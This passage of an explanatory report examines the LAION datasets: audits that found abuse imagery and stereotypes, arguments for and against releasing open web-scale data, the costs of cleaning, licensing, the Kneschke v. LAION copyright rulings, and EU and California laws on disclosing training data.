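For questions about bias, it is more useful to remove a whole group of images, such as all pictures of male engineers. *GUDA*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, estimates the effect of removing such a group from an image generator's training data. It briefly trains the finished model further to remove the group's influence. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it gives only an estimate, whereas Dai and Gifford's method gives an exact answer for the generators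 they built.

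## Whether such datasets should be released

In 2022, Google published a paper on its image generator Imagen but did not release the model. Google had trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M and cited the audit by Birhane and colleagues, which found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in that dataset. Google said it would withhold Imagen until there were further safeguards, partly because the model might have learned such stereotypes.

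Both supporters and critics of open datasets can cite this case. The audit influenced Google's decision, and outsiders could do the audit only because LAION had published its data. But Google had trained Imagen on LAION-400M anyway, and more than half of the model's training pairs came from internal collections that nobody outside the company could examine. Google later sold newer versions of Imagen.

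### The main positions

LAION says it publishes its data so that researchers outside large companies can repeat studies of models trained on it, and so that anyone can inspect it and report problems. It considers openness the safest approach as well as the best one for science. It compares datasets to open-source software, which a community checks and improves over time.

Publishing a dataset allows outside checks but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do them, and many people may already have copies by the time someone does. Birhane and colleagues reported on LAION-400M within months of its release, but the first systematic search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) came more than two years after the release. The NudeNet images were available for years before anyone reported the CSAM among them. Link rot also weakens LAION's claim that its datasets make research fully reproducible. When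 fewer than half of the sampled links still return the original image, a new team can't train on the same data as an earlier one.

In 2021, Birhane and colleagues praised LAION-400M as a "monumental effort" to open up a kind of data that only big companies had. They still concluded that its possible long-term harm, especially to marginalised people, outweighed the benefits of releasing it under such a permissive licence. They suggested a non-commercial, research-only licence, which would give researchers time to study and clean the data, but added that it would not settle the rights of the people in the pictures.

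Two years later, *Into the LAION's Den* gave more weight to access. It argues that every audit depends on open data, and that closed datasets make it harder for governments to write sensible rules. The two positions are compatible, because researchers could still do audits under a research-only licence. But who could do them would depend on how the licence defined a researcher. Vinay Prabhu, an author of both audits, signed them as an independent researcher, and a rule requiring a university or company affiliation might have excluded Prabhu. The artist Lapine also relied on open access, finding her medical photographs through a public search page.

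The Stanford report on CSAM in LAION-5B proposed stronger remedies. It called web-scale datasets highly problematic even after safety filtering, and said that ideally only researchers would use them, while developers would train publicly distributed models on smaller collections from better sources. It also advised against training a model on both pornography and pictures of children, and against continuing to distribute versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures.

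Birhane and colleagues and the Stanford report both accept giving such data to researchers. They disagree with LAION mainly about commercial use and how much the data should be cleaned before release.

### The cost of collecting and cleaning

LAION told donors in 2021 that every $5,000 would add at least a billion pairs to its dataset. Birhane and colleagues contrasted this with the cost of cleaning. Conceptual Captions and a similar dataset based on Wikipedia were cleaned by running a range of specialised programs over their images and texts, which can cost far more than $5,000 per billion pairs. Corrections also take a long time. ImageNet came out in 2009 with fewer than 15 million images, but its curators made their main corrections only between 2019 and 2021.

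The MONET dataset allows a rough comparison. Aubin and colleagues used about 175,000 hours of graphics-processor time to produce 103.8 million pairs. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is

$$\frac{175{,}000\times \$2}{103.8\text{ million pairs}}\approx \$3{,}400\text{ per million pairs}$$

LAION's estimate works out to $5 per million images. However, about 79 percent of MONET's computing time went into new captions, which make the data more useful as well as cleaner. Removing duplicates and filtering out small images, stock-photo sites and watermarks took about a sixth of the time, or nearly $500 per million images examined, which is still about 100 times LAION's figure. The breakdown doesn't list the filters for explicit images separately, but they probably took little time, since the listed items already add up to about 100 percent.

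Automatic safety checks are therefore fairly cheap, while human checking is harder to pay for. It is also hard on the people who do it. Birhane and colleagues describe nausea and headaches, as well as strong criticism from other AI researchers when such audits are published, which they say discourages similar work.

Auditors also have less money than the companies that use the data. *Into the LAION's Den* notes that a great many of the images were screenshots but does not estimate their share, because downloading the images and paying for image-recognition services would have cost too much. The paper asks funders and regulators to provide computing power for independent auditors.

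The work of cleaning a dataset is a good reason to make its builders do it before release, but a weaker reason to keep the data closed, since closed data needs the same cleaning. If the data is public, other people can at least reuse the results. For example, Aubin and colleagues removed 1.29 million images from MONET simply because LAION had dropped them from the stricter version of Re-LAION-5B.

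### Do companies benefit from secrecy?

LAION has faced several audits, a lawsuit and worldwide press coverage over its data. OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, so it has faced no comparable audit. A company that wants to avoid trouble therefore has a reason to disclose as little as possible. *Into the LAION's Den* criticises the papers on ALIGN, Imagen and Parti, another Google image generator, for omitting critical details about their training data.

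Copyright law adds to this incentive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) summarises the three American cases in which, to its staff's knowledge, a trial court had ruled directly on whether training on copyrighted works is "fair use", which needs no permission. In two, judges ruled that training language models on books was fair use. But in one of those two, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge also found that Anthropic had infringed copyright by downloading books from pirate sites, and the company agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Liability can thus depend on where the data came from, and a company that publishes its sources gives evidence to people who might sue it.

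Closed data isn't necessarily cleaner. Amazon's reviewers confirmed more abuse images in the company's training data than outside organisations confirmed in Stanford's search of LAION-5B, so a large, wealthy company can collect such images too. The two searches covered different amounts of data, which makes the counts weak evidence of which collection was worse. If only open datasets get bad publicity, the fairer remedy is to require more disclosure from everyone else. Closing LAION's datasets would remove some of the few that outsiders can inspect.

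### Licences and "research only"

A licence on a table of links covers only the table. LAION noted on its website, next to the CC-BY 4.0 licence for LAION-400M, that the images were under their own copyright. Birhane and colleagues call this a "diffusion of responsibility", because it leaves users to work out whether they may use each picture.

LAION advised people to use LAION-5B only for academic research, but the advice was not binding and companies used the dataset anyway. Companies had also sponsored it. *Into the LAION's Den* lists Hugging Face, Doodlebot and Stability AI, the funder of Stable Diffusion. In 2024, LAION wrote that industry often trains models on such datasets. It released Re-LAION-5B under Apache 2.0, another licence that permits commercial use, although people who download it must agree to use potentially explicit data for research.

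The history of LAION-5B shows that a recommendation fails, but it doesn't show that a binding ban would have failed too. A ban would have given careful companies a reason to avoid the dataset and LAION a possible basis for legal action, though it would still have been hard to enforce against developers who don't disclose their training data.

MONET shows that permissive licences can allow data to be used far from its original purpose. The images that Jasper took from LAION's English collection are now part of a dataset under Apache 2.0. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't own the web images, and that leaving out stock-photo sites reduces the number of restricted pictures but does not amount to legal clearance. Someone who sees only the licence could easily assume that the photographers had agreed.

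### What the alternatives would have prevented

Builders have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares them by their likely effect on the problems that auditors found.

| Measure | What it would have prevented | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Links instead of images | New downloads of pictures that someone has taken offline | Private and illegal pictures that are still online |
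| Gated access | Anonymous downloads | All the harmful content |
| Screening against hash lists | Perhaps half of the known abuse images, or more with perceptual hashes | Abuse images not yet on a list, and all other problems |
| Deleting images with a high explicit score | Most of the known abuse images and much of the pornography | Hateful captions and private photographs |
| Published audit statistics | Nothing directly | Everything that users don't act on |
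| Licensed or public-domain images | Most copyright disputes | Pictures of people who never agreed |
| Outside audits of closed data | Some undetected problems in companies' data | Problems in data that companies don't show to auditors |

Gated access would have been most useful in December 2023, when LAION had to ask unknown people to delete their copies. With a list of users, it could have written to them directly. But restricting access to the dataset doesn't stop the spread of models trained on it. Birhane and colleagues warn that a model can memorise illegal pictures, so anyone who shares the model may also be sharing those pictures.

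Deleting explicit images would have been simple, because LAION's own classifier had already scored them. When LAION checked its data against hash lists in 2024, the overwhelming majority of the matches had a score above 0.99. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B drops every image that scores above 0.45, and all its removals together amount to only about 3 percent of the dataset. The high scores of the matches are partly due to Thiel's search, which started with images LAION had marked as explicit. But about half of the matches came from the Canadian hash list, which LAION compared with the entire dataset, so his method can't fully explain the scores. The classifier's false alarms are mostly pictures of women, however, so deleting everything it flags would skew the data further.

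Openly licensed pictures are much scarcer than web pictures. MONET's Creative Commons source started with 14.6 million images and supplied 11 million of them, about 11 percent of the final dataset. A photographer can also license a picture without asking the people in it, so a licensed collection could still include a family photograph with a child's name.

Developers may not need billions of pictures, though. Aubin and colleagues trained an image generator on MONET alone and tested it with GenEval, which measures how well pictures match their prompts. It scored 0.74, compared with 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.87 for Qwen-Image, a model about five times as large. Their model has a newer design than Stable Diffusion, which explains some of the difference. They also trained the same model on a random sample the size of MONET, drawn from the original 2.9 billion pairs, and that version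 did worse. Good selection and captions can therefore make up for a much smaller dataset. This result doesn't show whether 11 million licensed pictures would be enough.

Audit statistics help only if someone acts on them. MONET comes with estimates of who appears in its images and the positions of detected faces, so users can rebalance the data or leave out portraits. LAION's 2021 check of LAION-400M showed how much its tagger missed, but LAION did not treat this as a problem.

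Outside audits are the only measure in the table that would cover data like Google's internal collections. An auditor could run classifiers and hash lists on a company's computers without publishing the images, which would protect both trade secrets and the people pictured. *Into the LAION's Den* urges companies to audit their own data but considers this less credible than an independent audit. An independent auditor would still depend on the company for access, and people like Lapine still could not search for their own pictures.

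### LAION's video dataset of 2026

In August 2026, LAION and several research institutes released a video dataset called LAION-BVD. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) describe extracting 1.3 billion video links from Common Crawl. They tried to download 130 million of the videos and got 80 million, totaling 13.5 million hours. About 97 percent came from YouTube. They also used a model to caption 300 million still frames, so the release includes a new image-text dataset.

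The links and the captioned parts are on Hugging Face. Research institutions can download the full videos after they accept terms of use, but an independent researcher may be unable to get them. The project's website, *LAION Big Video Dataset*, states that the release is "exclusively for research purposes and not for commercial use". These conditions are much stricter than the licences of LAION-400M and Re-LAION-5B, and close to what Birhane and colleagues suggested in 2021.

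Distributing the videos themselves avoids link rot but loses the main benefit of links, because copies stay in the dataset after someone deletes the original from YouTube. About 22 percent of the videos, nearly 18 million, are in the category "People & Blogs", and many of these are probably home videos.

Hochlehnert and colleagues added no safety filters during collection, because the video platforms already moderate their content. This fits poorly with LAION's own 2024 advice to screen web data against hash lists. Stanford researchers had found many of the abuse images in LAION-5B on mainstream platforms that scan uploads. YouTube's moderation probably makes its videos safer than pictures from random websites. But moderators only look for videos that break the platform's rules, so moderation wouldn't keep a parent's video of a child's birthday party out of the dataset.

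### Kneschke v. LAION

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over a single photograph in LAION-5B. Publishing links instead of images did not protect LAION from the lawsuit, because its software had downloaded a preview of the photograph to check whether it matched its caption. The photograph was on a stock-photo agency's website, whose terms prohibited access by bots.

A Hamburg court dismissed the case in September 2024, and the city's Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces a court press release, reports that the appeal judges found that two exceptions in German copyright law allowed LAION to copy the photograph without permission.

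Section 44b permits copying for text and data mining, which means analysing works automatically to find patterns or other information. The judges decided that comparing a picture with its caption is this kind of analysis, so they did not have to decide whether training a model is too. Owners can opt out, but for works online the opt-out must be machine-readable. The agency's terms were in ordinary language, and Kneschke had not shown that machines could read such a notice in the second half of 2021. Language models have improved a lot since then, so a court might decide differently about a download made today.

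The other exception, Section 60d, covers research organisations with non-commercial purposes. It refers to the definition of data mining in Section 44b but not to the opt-out, so an owner's objection makes no difference. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, calls it a "broad and unrestricted" exception. Companies use LAION's data to make money, but the judges said that an open-source project by its nature makes its results available to everyone, including companies. LAION therefore did not lose its status as a research organisation by releasing the data openly. A company that collected the same pictures for its own products could not rely on this exception.

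In November 2025, a Munich court took a narrower view of Section 44b when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the exception covers copying to assemble training data but not copying during training. The database lists an appeal. If both rulings stand, LAION may build and share a dataset in Germany that a company there may not freely use to train a model. Copyright owners would then have more reason to sue developers than dataset builders.

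Kneschke took his case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026. On 9 September, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was "poised" to send the dispute to the EU's top court. The questions concern data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception. The German exceptions are based on an EU directive, so an answer from the EU court would affect dataset builders in every member state. LAION has won twice, but neither ruling is final. The rulings concern only copyright, so they don't settle whether LAION may process pictures of people under privacy law.

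### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. In its July 2025 template, the European Commission asks them to name the large public datasets they used and the websites they copied most from. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025 and will apply to older ones from August 2027. The summary should show whether a company trained on LAION's data, which would make a ban on commercial use easier to enforce. However, nobody could use it to count the slurs or private photographs in a closed dataset.

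California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI sued to stop the law a few days before it took effect. The company argued that training datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also objected to the law under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

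On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law, AB 2013, during xAI's lawsuit. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) notes that the ruling did not end the case, and xAI appealed. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected the appeals court's opinion later in the year and that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

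Another California bill, AB 412, would have required developers to tell copyright owners whether particular works were in the training data, which a summary doesn't show. Under its last version, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), a copyright owner could have sent a developer the registration numbers of their works. The developer would then have had 30 days to search its training data, including for cropped or resized copies, and list the works it found. Each day of delay would have counted as a separate violation, with damages of at least $1,000, but developers would have had 30 days to correct a violation before a lawsuit.

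Supporters of the bill argued that artists had to file an expensive lawsuit just to find out whether a company had used their work. The Concept Art Association, one of the bill's sponsors, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that thousands of illustrators had found all their works in training data. The illustrators presumably searched public datasets such as LAION's, because they had no way to search closed ones.

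Industry groups replied that the searches were not feasible, could expose confidential information and would burden small companies most. They also argued that federal copyright law might override the bill. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that developers would have to compare huge amounts of web data with a copyright register that was not designed for this. The final version reduced that problem by requiring owners to supply the registration numbers. But owners did not have to send a usable copy of the work, so a developer might have had to search for a picture without knowing what it looked like.

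The bill would have helped few of the people in LAION's datasets. It covered pictures only if they were registered or indexed with the US Copyright Office, and most people don't register their family photographs. It also gave rights to the owner of a picture rather than to the person in it.

Its exemptions would have rewarded openness, however, because developers would not have had to answer requests about a model trained only on datasets that anyone can get for free. A model trained entirely on LAION-400M would probably have qualified, but one also trained on a company's private collection, as Imagen was, would not. It is less clear whether a gated dataset like Re-LAION-5B would have counted as publicly available.

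The California Senate Appropriations Committee stopped the bill on 13 August 2026 by holding it without a vote to advance it, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.
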